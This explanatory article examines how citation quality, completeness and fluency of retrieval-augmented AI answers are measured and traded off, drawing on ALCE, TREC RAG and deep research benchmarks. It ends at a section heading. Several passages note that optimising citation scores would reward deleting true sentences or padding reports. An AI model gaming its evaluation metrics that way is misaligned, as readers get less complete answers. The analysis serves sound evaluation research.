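# Weighing citation quality against completeness and fluency when AI answers are scored

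## What is being traded off, and how is each side measured?

Some AI systems answer a question by first searching a collection of documents, often the open web, for relevant passages. A language model then reads the passages and writes an answer that cites them sentence by sentence. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Chatbots with web search use it, and so do deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report with citations.

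Citations let a reader check an answer, but a well-cited answer can still skip half of what the reader asked or read like a list of disconnected facts. Developers therefore assess both how well the cited sources support the text and how complete and readable the answer is. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign that draws on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for its human assessors, has a RAG competition that scores both. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest rules. Systems answer 119 questions in at most 1,024 words each, and they earn credit for winning side-by-side comparisons, covering key facts and citing sources that support each sentence. Irankhah and colleagues expected these goals to conflict, because a dense string of facts does well on coverage, while a person comparing two answers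 may prefer good organisation and direct advice.

### Where the scores go

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can yield different answers. The easiest way to use a score is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, generating four answers per question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall (defined below).

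Developers also use scores to train models. They can collect preference data, which consists of many pairs of answers with the better one marked, based on either a person's judgment or a comparison of scores. They then train the model to write more like the preferred answers. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model that scores answers.

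Developers have changed how they get that number. WebGPT, a 2021 system from OpenAI, learned from human preferences between cited answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) used a dedicated model that scored whether each quoted passage supported the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer practice for questions whose answers no program can check. Developers write a rubric for each question, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, then marks each criterion, and the marks add up to the reward, so the judge is in effect the reward model.

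Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one way to train a model using rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so training reinforces the first, discourages the last two, and does neither to the second. Only differences within the group count. If the reward is a sum that includes fluency and all four answers are equally fluent, the fluency term has no effect on training in that round, whatever its weight.

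All of these measurements depend on the judge. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared their system with the organisers' baseline on 20 questions. When they changed only the AI judge, their system's win rate rose from 17.5% to 45.0%.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Later work builds on definitions that Gao and colleagues published in 2023 with ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. The models they tested, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, are now outdated, but the formulas are still the natural place to start.

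ALCE splits an answer into sentences, treats each as a statement, and allows each statement up to three citations to 100-word passages. It checks the citations with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter language model that tests for entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. The model's output, φ(premise, statement), is 1 if the premise entails the statement and 0 if it does not.

A statement has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it has 0. The answer's score is the average:

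*citation recall = statements that their cited passages jointly entail ÷ all statements*

Citation precision goes citation by citation. A citation *c* on a statement *s* is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

- (a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not entail the statement by itself;
- (b) φ(the other citations on *s*, *s*) = 1, so the remaining passages still entail the statement once *c* is gone.

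A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and the answer's score is again the average:

*citation precision = citations that score 1 ÷ all citations*

Part (b) covers citations that support a sentence only in combination. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page alone supports the whole sentence, but removing either would leave part of it unsupported, so both citations count. They also combine citation precision and recall into citation F1, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

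Here is a four-sentence answer to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn.

| Sentence | What it cites | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaves look green because they contain chlorophyll. | Source A, which says so | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. In autumn the chlorophyll breaks down and yellow pigments show through. | Source B, which says so, and source C, a page on raking lawns | 1 | 1 of 2 |
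| 3. Sunny days and cool nights bring out the reds. | Source D, a list of trees that turn red | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4. Shedding its leaves helps a tree save water in winter. | Nothing | 0 | None to count |

Citation recall and citation precision are both 2/4, so citation F1 is 0.5. Sources C and D both score 0, but for different reasons. C is "irrelevant" in the technical sense because it does not entail sentence 2, and B entails that sentence without it. D scores 0 because sentence 3, which cites it, has a recall of 0. D is not technically irrelevant, because no other source supports sentence 3.

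Deleting citations C and D raises precision to 2/2 and leaves recall at 2/4, but no sentence is better supported than before, so precision alone is weak evidence of how well an answer is supported. Irankhah and colleagues made the same kind of edit to their TREC entry, using an AI judge to check each citation and dropping the ones it found unsupported. The team measured a rise in precision from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731, and 24.3% of the answers' units were left with no citation.

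### Other ways of counting the same thing

Liu and colleagues used human annotators where ALCE uses TRUE. Their annotators also first remove statements that need no source, such as a closing question about whether the user wants to learn more. If sentence 4 above were such a question, recall would be 2/3 by their method but still 2/4 by ALCE's.

Liu and colleagues also recognise partial support. They count a citation if it fully supports the sentence, or if it supports part of the sentence and all the citations together support the whole, but none does so alone. ALCE can't detect partial support because TRUE gives only yes or no. If a sentence cites three pages, two of which jointly cover the claim while the third covers half of it, ALCE marks the third as irrelevant, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. When ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant,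 human annotators agreed 66.1% of the time. Its overall agreement with people was better, at 85.1% for recall and 77.6% for precision.

More recent evaluations often use an AI judge and allow half marks. In the TREC competition, full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). In its example, one sentence has partial support, one has full support and one has no citation, so precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. To save labour, the 2025 assessors read only the first source cited for each sentence. On the leaf answer, that rule would give a recall of 2/4 but a precision of 2/3, because assessors would not read the page on raking lawns. *CiteEval* (2025) replaces separate precision and recall scores with a rating from 1 to 5 for each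 sentence's citations, taking off marks for missing or superfluous sources.

Two papers can report "citation recall" and mean different things. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the share of a sentence's supporting sources that it cites. The paper also distinguishes two failures that ALCE's recall scores as 0. A sentence may have no support in anything the system retrieved, or it may be supported by a retrieved document that the system did not cite.

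Citation scores depend even on the size of the chunks that models are asked to cite, so scores from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, split the same documents into chunks of different lengths and asked four models to cite the chunks. With two-sentence chunks, and among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences in total, a model with 8 billion parameters had a citation F1 of 0.536, compared with 0.398 and 0.393 for models with 70 and 120 billion. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model.

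A stronger AI judge does not solve this problem either. Leung and colleagues tested eight AI judges on 624 claim-citation pairs, many with deliberate errors, against human-reviewed labels. The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether the source supports the claim ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping margins of error. Among judges with similar overall scores, some tended to accept bad citations and others to reject good ones. Training a model against one of these judges would reinforce whichever mistake that judge tends to make.

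### Measuring the answer itself

Gao and colleagues call the other side "correctness", but they mostly measure completeness, or how much of a reference answer appears in the system's answer. For factual questions with several valid answers, they use short-answer recall, the share of known short answers that appear word for word in the text. For example, a system asked when the US broke away from England should mention both the declaration of 1776 and the treaty of 1783, and it scores 1/2 if it gives only the first. String matching ignores the surrounding sentence, however, so an answer that says "It was certainly not 1783" would still earn credit for 1783.

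"Why" and "how" questions have no such strings, so ALCE uses claim recall for them. A language model writes three short claims from a reference answer, TRUE checks whether the system's answer entails each one, and the score is the share that pass. Three claims from one person's answer cover little, so a good explanation that makes different points can score zero. In TREC, assessors or language models instead extract key facts, called nuggets, from many documents and label the indispensable ones "vital". Completeness is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Human and automatic matching can produce very different scores. For the same batch of 25 questions, Irankhah and colleagues report that their system's vital coverage was 0.461 under human assessment and 0.077 under automatic assessment.

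For long reports the usual measure is rubric coverage. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives the formula that one benchmark, ResearcherBench, uses:

*coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight that experts gave criterion *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if an AI judge finds that the report meets it and 0 if not. A report that meets the criteria with weights 3 and 1 and misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6. Some evaluations skip the weights and use the share of criteria that a report meets. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one that also gives a criterion −1 if the sentence that would satisfy it cites a source article on a blocked list, so the completeness score also depends on which sources the report cites.

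Rubric coverage scores tend to rise with report length. *RubricAtlas* (2026) found that they rose by 9.2 points per unit of log length under one AI judge and by 5.7 under another. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a report's length goes with roughly 6 or 4 extra points, respectively. Some of that increase is surely legitimate, since longer reports have room for more content, but these data cannot show how much is due to padding. AI judges also disagree with one another. *Autorubric* (2026) had AI judges mark ResearcherBench's 931 criteria and found 78.5% raw agreement, or a kappa of 0.53 after correcting for chance (1 would be perfect agreement). The judges disagreed more often about criteria on critical analysis than about whether a report listed certain items.

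Fluency is harder to measure. ALCE, by Gao and colleagues, uses MAUVE, which compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) explains that MAUVE turns each text into a single vector, sorts all the vectors into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread across the clusters. The closer the match, the higher the score. The original paper, *MAUVE* (2021), presented sensitivity to length as a strength, because text from that era's models lost focus as it went on and the score fell accordingly. This sensitivity is a problem for cited answers, which can score lower merely for being longer than the human references. Gao and colleagues therefore cut every text to 100 words and treated MAUVE as a sanity check. Kornhardt and colleagues add that the score changes with the number of texts and clusters, and that a common version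 fails to detect random words at the start of a text. MAUVE also cannot score a single answer, so it cannot be used to choose between two candidates.

The last measure is human ratings. Liu and colleagues measured perceived utility by having annotators rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that a response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". They measured fluency with a parallel question about whether the text was fluent and cohesive. The annotators gave both ratings before they examined the citations. This mimics ordinary reading, but it is also a flaw, because people who don't know the answer to their question are badly placed to spot a mistake that is stated confidently.

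### Support, truth and completeness

The human test behind most citation scores measures whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to this source, …" followed by the statement. They say that they avoid judging factuality and that the quality of the source needs a separate measure.

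Their running example shows why. George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, so a page with those dates supports the sentence "he was 25 when it came out". If the page wrongly gave his birth year as 1945, "he was 23" would be fully supported but false, while "he was 25" with no citation would be true but score 0. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) also points out that a wrong answer can have correct citations, and adds that a citation can support a claim without being where the model got it. Gao and colleagues prioritize citation recall because it "entails a well-supported and truthful answer". It is fair to call an answer with high citation recall well-supported, but recall ensures that the answer is truthful only when the sources are right.

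Completeness is also separate, and it is the quality that citation scores can most easily push down. Removing sentences 3 and 4 from the leaf answer, along with the page on raking lawns, gives a citation recall of 2/2 and a citation precision of 2/2, for a perfect F1. Training on citation F1 alone would reward these deletions, even though both sentences were true. The shorter answer no longer mentions the reds or explains why the leaves fall, so its coverage drops from 4/4 to 2/4 on a rubric with one equally weighted criterion per sentence.

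## Does better citation make answers less complete?

Better citation can make answers less complete, because the easiest way to raise a citation score is to write less. In the answer about autumn leaves, deleting the two unsupported sentences raises citation recall from 0.5 to 1 but also removes half of the information.

The same arithmetic applies to adding a sentence. Suppose the cited sources support *s* of an answer's *n* sentences, and one more sentence would have a probability *p* of being supported. Adding it changes the expected citation recall from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *s*/*n*. A system therefore has a stronger incentive to stop writing when its answer is already well supported. At a recall of 0.5, adding any sentence that is more likely than not to be supported raises the expected score, but at 0.9, adding a sentence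 with an 85% chance of support lowers it.

This loss of completeness also appears in real reports. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a research agent small enough to run on a laptop. In each of 63 tasks, the agent wrote a cited brief on the topic of a published research paper. Chaganti measured how many of the works in that paper's reference list (17.7 on average) the brief cited. This measures completeness only roughly, since a brief can cite a work and miss what matters in it. Chaganti calls the measure "citation recall", but it differs from Gao and colleagues' measure of the same name.

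When Chaganti added a step that drops unsupported claims, the share of cited claims with support rose from 0.437 to 0.689, but the share of expected works that the brief cited fell from 0.385 to 0.267. Compared with that step, a step that rewrote weak claims kept slightly more of the expected works (0.299), but a slightly smaller share of cited claims had support (0.659).

A system can also raise citation recall without deleting anything, either by citing the right page for a sentence it has already written or by searching again and finding a page that supports it. Neither makes the answer shorter, so whether better citation makes an answer less complete depends on how the system improves its citations.

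### The ALCE experiments

In 2023, Gao and colleagues compared several set-ups on the ALCE benchmark. The scores are now out of date, but the comparisons still show that completeness and citation quality sometimes rise and fall together and sometimes don't. ALCE has three sets of 1,000 questions each. ASQA contains factual questions with several valid short answers, ELI5 contains "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI asks for lists. In the basic set-up, ChatGPT read five 100-word passages and wrote a cited answer. The table gives percentages for ASQA, where completeness is short-answer recall, and ELI5, where it is claim recall.

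| Set-up | ASQA completeness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 completeness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, 10 summarised passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 12.5 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers by citation recall | 40.2 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 14.2 | 44.0 |
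| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 48.5 |

ChatGPT could read only about five full passages at once, but it could read ten summaries, which took up roughly a sixth of the space on ASQA. The summaries gave the model more answers but less detail about each, and on ASQA completeness rose while citation recall fell. When Gao and colleagues let the model open the full text of passages it chose, citation recall recovered to 73.4, but completeness dropped to 39.1. This apparent trade-off did not hold everywhere. On ELI5 neither score moved by more than half a point, and on QAMPARI completeness rose from 20.8 to 23.6 and citation recall from 20.5 to 23.6.

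The trade-off between completeness and citation quality was sharpest when ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached to each sentence the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. On ELI5, these answers were half again as complete as answers written from passages, but had less than a third of the citation recall. On QAMPARI, completeness was also higher (32.9 against 20.8) and citation recall lower (10.0 against 20.5). Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model when it had sources to read. The answers from memory were often correct, but didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the program to find a match.

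Grounding answers in sources may not have to make them much less complete. GPT-4 with 20 passages scored 18.3 for completeness on ELI5, almost the same as ChatGPT from memory, and its citation recall was three times as high. GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of ChatGPT's loss in completeness came from being bad at using sources.

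The most direct test of selecting answers by citation score is to choose the best of four by citation recall alone. Doing so raised citation recall by 11.2 points on ASQA and 18.2 on ELI5, and completeness barely changed. The drop of 0.6 points on ELI5 amounts to 18 claims out of 3,000. The automatic score overstates the gain in citation recall, because picking the highest score also favors answers that the checking model scores too highly. In a sample that people checked, citation recall still rose from 74.7 to 79.3 on ASQA and from 50.8 to 59.7 on ELI5, but the automatic score for the same ASQA answers rose more, from 75.3 to 83.9.

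Completeness probably fell so little partly because all four answers came from the same model, with the same instructions and passages, so none was likely to be only two sentences long. Training on the same score could push a model to write much shorter answers than it normally would, so this result can't show that completeness would fall as little with training.

Giving GPT-4 20 passages instead of 5 improved both completeness and citation recall on all three sets of questions. On QAMPARI, completeness rose from 22.2 to 29.6 and citation recall from 25.9 to 27.4. A version of ChatGPT that could read longer inputs did not benefit from the same change. On ASQA, its completeness was 36.1 with either number of passages, and its citation recall fell from 76.2 to 73.7.

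### The same model with and without citations

Most of those comparisons changed the passages or the model. A cleaner test keeps the model, questions and passages the same and varies only whether the model has to cite.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came close to testing this with two small, now outdated models of 7 billion parameters each. In both of their prompts, they asked for an accurate, engaging and concise answer that used only the search results provided. In one, they also told the model to cite a source for every factual claim. On ELI5, asking for citations lowered completeness from 11.3 to 9.9 (12%) for Zephyr and from 13.0 to 11.8 (9%) for LLaMA 2.

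Qi and colleagues also had a method for adding citations to a finished answer by tracing which passages had influenced the model's choice of words. They applied it to answers written with and without the citing prompt, so they could compare how well the passages supported the text even where the model had cited nothing itself. Zephyr's citation F1 was 45.6 with the citing prompt and 34.1 without it, and LLaMA 2's was 27.6 with it and 20.6 without. Asking for citations apparently made the models write text that the passages supported better but that left out more of what the reference answers contained.

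Training a model to cite can also make its answers less complete. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found this in *C2-Cite* when they trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same example answers, one with citations and one without. They suspect that markers such as "[2]" carry little information for a model trained on ordinary text, and that producing them draws its attention away from the content. To address this, they give each marker the average of the numerical representations of the words in its source, so that it carries some information about what the source says.

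Their explanation predicts that better markers will improve both scores and that removing them will hurt both, and the results fit. On ASQA, removing the informative markers cut citation F1 from 75.3 to 48.8 and completeness from 48.8 to 40.9. The full system also had the highest averages for both citation F1 and completeness of all the methods tested.

Lists were an exception. Yu and colleagues trained three versions of their system on data of increasing quality. On ASQA and ELI5, citation and completeness scores both rose with each version. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, citation F1 rose from 18.5 to 19.5 to 29.6, while completeness fell from 16.6 to 15.6 to 13.8. One likely reason is that ALCE treats each list item as a separate statement, so leaving out an item with a doubtful source raises the citation score but lowers completeness, just as deleting a sentence does in the leaf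 answer.

Yu and colleagues also repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with summarised passages and found the opposite trade-off. With Llama 3, summaries raised citation F1 on ASQA from 57.9 to 68.1 and lowered completeness from 38.6 to 23.5. In the original 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, summaries had raised completeness and lowered citation recall. The direction of the trade-off depended on the model or the details of the set-up, so a developer can't assume that a trade-off measured on one system will hold for another.

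Some evidence points the other way altogether. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked models to follow every claim with the name of its source and a word-for-word quotation. They tried three versions of this. One relied on the prompt alone, another corrected quotations that were nearly right, and the strictest blocked any output that broke the required format. On biomedical questions from a benchmark called BioASQ, all three versions beat answers without citations on every type of question:

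| BioASQ question type | No citations | Prompt alone | Quotations corrected | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| List | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| Summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |

These gains are much larger than the losses in the other studies, but they are harder to interpret. Except on the yes/no questions, the scores measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. That overlap can rise because the answer sticks closer to its sources, even if it tells the reader nothing more. The yes/no baseline also looks suspiciously weak. Those questions are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If 63% of the correct answers were "yes", a system that always answered "yes" would score about 38.6. Some of the apparent benefit of citing may therefore come from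 a problem with the answers that didn't cite.

Results on the other benchmarks were less favourable. On ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, correcting the quotations raised the score for list questions from 17.3 to 20.2 and barely changed the score for summaries. Asking for citations in the prompt improved scores on ExpertQA's yes/no questions and on ASQA, but enforcing a rigid format removed the gain. Yes/no questions scored 49.0 without citations, 60.7 with the prompt alone and 38.5 with the format enforced. ASQA scores were 12.5 without citations, 26.7 with the prompt alone, 15.3 with corrected quotations and 12.5 with the enforced format, partly because models often failed to produce a valid quotation and had to decline.

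In the chunk-size experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models always saw the whole document and always had to cite it, and only the size of the chunks they cited changed. Compared with single-sentence chunks, the best size for each model raised citation F1 by 18% to 59%, while overall correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Correctness fell only for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Its score dropped from 0.631 to 0.617, while its citation improved by 27.8%.

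The burden here falls mostly on readers. For two of the models, the best chunk size was 32 sentences, and the precision measure counts a chunk as relevant if any part of it is. A citation can therefore get a perfect precision score even if the reader has to search 32 sentences for the relevant one.

### Deep research agents

Reports by deep research agents are much longer, and several benchmarks score their coverage and citations separately. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source agents on 231 questions. To measure coverage, an AI agent researches each question and turns the essential facts it finds into yes/no questions about the report. "Citation integrity" is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support. Both scores are out of 100.

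Among the three agents, weaker citation did not always come with better coverage. Smolagents Open Deep Research, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best coverage at 75.95 but a citation integrity of only 4.78. LangChain's agent, running on GPT-5, had the best citation integrity, though it was only 15.92. Tongyi Deep Research had the lowest citation integrity, 1.03, and also trailed on coverage and reasoning.

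The agents scored low for different reasons. The Smolagents agent and Tongyi rarely cited anything, whereas LangChain's agent cited more often, but its sources frequently failed to support its claims. Because the score is a harmonic mean, an agent that cites only 2.5% of its claims scores about 4.9 even if every citation is right. The Smolagents agent's low score therefore reflects missing citations, and we can't tell from it whether the pages the agent read supported what it wrote. An agent that fails to cite a page it used could add the citation without removing anything from its answer.

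Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found nearly the opposite weakness in current systems, which cite evidence but still struggle to give experts everything they asked for. Their benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks, a 101-item rubric, and separate checks of the claims against their sources.

The two benchmarks tested different agents and count citations differently. DEER checks an uncited sentence against the source cited for an earlier sentence that it depends on. In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells reaching efficiencies above 45%, and the next sentence explains, without a citation, that the increase is due to layers of different semiconductors. DEER counts the explanation as supported if the source cited for the first sentence backs it up, whereas ALCE would give the explanation a citation recall of 0.

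That choice affects how much completeness appears to lower a report's citation score. A complete report includes sentences that explain a fact or connect it to another one, and writers often don't repeat the citation in them. A rule that requires a citation on every sentence counts these uncited sentences as failures. Under DEER's rule, they don't lower the score as long as the earlier source supports them.

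### What the system finds and what it reads

An answer that sticks to its sources can't be more complete than the sources. Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages for an ASQA question contained 56.8% of the valid short answers. ChatGPT gave 40.4%, so it missed many of the answers it had been shown. On ELI5, also with five passages, its responses included at least as large a share of the wanted claims as the passages did, which suggests that the model was filling gaps from memory.

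Chaganti separated finding sources from reading them. The laptop agent used either papers it had retrieved itself or papers from the list of expected works, and it saw 400 to 1,500 characters of each. The table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported and the share of expected works that the agent cited.

| Papers supplied | Characters shown per paper | Claims with support | Expected works cited |
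|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the agent | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 |
| Retrieved by the agent | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 |
| From the expected list | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 |
| From the expected list | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 |

Showing the agent more of each paper made its claims better supported but hardly changed which works it cited. The improvement didn't come from writing less, since with retrieved papers the average number of cited claims rose slightly, from 19.2 to 20.7. Supplying the right papers had a large effect on coverage but almost no effect on support once the agent could read 1,500 characters.

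The coverage figure breaks down neatly:

*expected works cited = expected works retrieved × share of those that the agent cites*

Retrieval found 43.2% of the expected works, and the agent cited between 91% and 93% of those, or about 40% of all expected works. Better writing could add at most about 3 percentage points, and any further gain would have to come from better search. Support had plenty of room to improve, since about 42% of cited claims were unsupported even in the best case.

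The experiment used one small model and one collection of papers. The first 400 characters also tend to cover only the title and part of the abstract, so showing more text also changed the kind of text shown. A second automatic judge agreed only moderately with the first (kappa of 0.50), but its scores showed a similar rise in support, from 0.44 to 0.61 with retrieved papers. Chaganti also points out that replacing short curated excerpts with full pages lowered citation F1 in Deng and colleagues' *WebCiteS*. More text probably helps until the model can no longer pick out the relevant part, and that point will differ from model to model.

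### When the trade-off is real

A system faces a real trade-off between citation quality and completeness if it is already doing the best it can with its sources, so that improving one score must worsen the other. If it could improve both, the problem is a weak system rather than a trade-off.

Suppose a good answer makes ten points, and the retrieved sources support six of them. The system writes one sentence per point, cites correctly and adds no padding. It can leave out the other four points or include some of them from memory.

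| Points added from memory | Completeness | Citation recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Every row is the best available answer of its kind, and no amount of skill in writing will combine the completeness of the last row with the citation recall of the first. The product stays the same because it equals the number of supported points divided by the number of points wanted. Under these assumptions,

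*completeness × citation recall ≤ share of the wanted points that the sources support*

Now take a system that makes four of the six supported points and adds two from memory. It has a completeness of 0.6 and a citation recall of 0.67, for a product of 0.4. It could add the two supported points it missed and raise both scores, to 0.8 and 0.75. It faces no trade-off yet. (The limit does depend on there being no padding. Well-cited sentences that nobody asked for would raise citation recall and make the answer no more complete.)

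ALCE's figures fit this model only roughly, because a sentence can make several points or none. In the basic set-up on ASQA, ChatGPT's product was 0.404 × 0.736, or about 0.30, while the five passages would have allowed up to 0.568. Choosing the best of four answers raised the product to 0.34. ChatGPT was far enough below the limit that it could have cited better without giving less complete answers.

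Qi and colleagues' comparison of two prompts comes closer to showing a necessary trade-off, since the models and passages stayed the same while the citation and completeness scores moved in opposite directions. But models that small were surely also leaving out points the passages supported, so the results show that asking for citations made those models less complete, but don't show that the loss was unavoidable.

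The GPT-4 results with 20 passages suggest that better search raises the limit on how complete a fully cited answer can be, but only for points that someone has published. An answer to "why does my sourdough collapse?" might benefit from a baker's rule of thumb that no retrievable page contains, and a report may draw a conclusion that goes further than any of its sources. The system can leave out such a sentence, which makes the answer less complete, or include it and accept lower citation recall.

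## Does better citation make answers less fluent or less useful to readers?

Copying sources closely makes answers clumsier and less useful, but a well-cited answer doesn't have to copy. The best-known evidence that good citation conflicts with fluency and usefulness is from 2023, when the search engine with the most precise citations also copied the most and got the lowest ratings from readers. A controlled test a year later varied how freely a model could reword the same evidence. Readers found its condensed answers about as useful as a commercial chatbot's, and sentences in the condensed answers were five times as likely to be fully supported by their citations.

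Researchers call text *extractive* if it copies its sources closely and *abstractive* if it rewords, condenses and combines them.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four annotators found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall) and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). On average, they rated the answers 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived utility, so answers that seemed good often lacked support. The engines are long out of date, but later studies still build on these results.

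| Engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility | Fluency | Overlap with sources (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 | 4.40 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 | 4.51 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 4.59 | 28.6 |

The study's most striking result was a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility. The table is enough to reproduce it. Average precision is 74.45 and average utility is 4.50. Multiplying each engine's distance from one average by its distance from the other, and adding up the four products, gives −3.766. The squared distances add up to 353.29 for precision and 0.044 for utility, so:

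*r = −3.766 ÷ √(353.29 × 0.044) = −0.96*

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, and this line is nearly flat. The utility ratings span only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Precision ten percentage points higher went with a utility rating about 0.11 points lower.

The line also rests on only four points, one for each engine. Each point is a reliable average of more than 1,100 answers, but four points can line up by chance. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, four engines will show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4.5% of the time.

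The evidence of a tradeoff is much weaker for citation recall. Recall's correlation with utility is −0.53, but with only four engines, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance almost half the time. The negative correlation also depends entirely on YouChat, which rarely cited anything. Among the other three engines, the correlation is +0.96.

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that citation recall and precision were both inversely related to fluency and perceived utility. In the later version, they claimed an inverse relationship only between precision and perceived utility. Even in the first version, they said that they didn't think the conflict was fundamental, and that engines could be fluent, useful and reliably cited at the same time.

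### Did copying cause the low ratings?

Liu and colleagues think that copying explains the pattern. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution, while YouChat gave a relevant and balanced answer without citing anything.

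To test the idea, Liu and colleagues compared the engines' sentences with the passages that supported them. They used BLEU, which measures how many sequences of words two texts share, and BERTScore, which also picks up paraphrases. Bing Chat stood out on both. Across the four engines, each measure correlated with citation precision at 0.80.

This explanation fits Bing Chat much better than it fits the other engines. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between BLEU and precision falls to −0.41. Perplexity.ai copied the least, yet it had the highest citation recall and the second-highest precision, and its utility rating was only 0.06 below YouChat's. So even in 2023, one engine cited comparatively well without copying much or being rated much less useful than YouChat.

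Comparing types of question instead of engines reverses the main result. The 1,450 questions fall into 12 groups, and the groups with more precise citations also tended to have higher utility ratings (correlation +0.74). This is probably because a question is easy both to answer and to cite when a web page already answers it directly.

Copying seems to reduce perceived utility most when no page has a ready-made answer. YouChat's lead over Bing Chat in perceived utility was 0.41 points on new Reddit questions and 0.38 on the Oxford essay questions. On questions that a Wikipedia list or table could answer, the lead was only 0.07 to 0.21, although Bing Chat's citations were about as precise there. YouChat did also lead by 0.37 on one group of questions that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. But if precise citation itself made answers seem less useful, Bing Chat should have trailed by about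 as much on the list and table questions.

### The same evidence, reworded to different degrees

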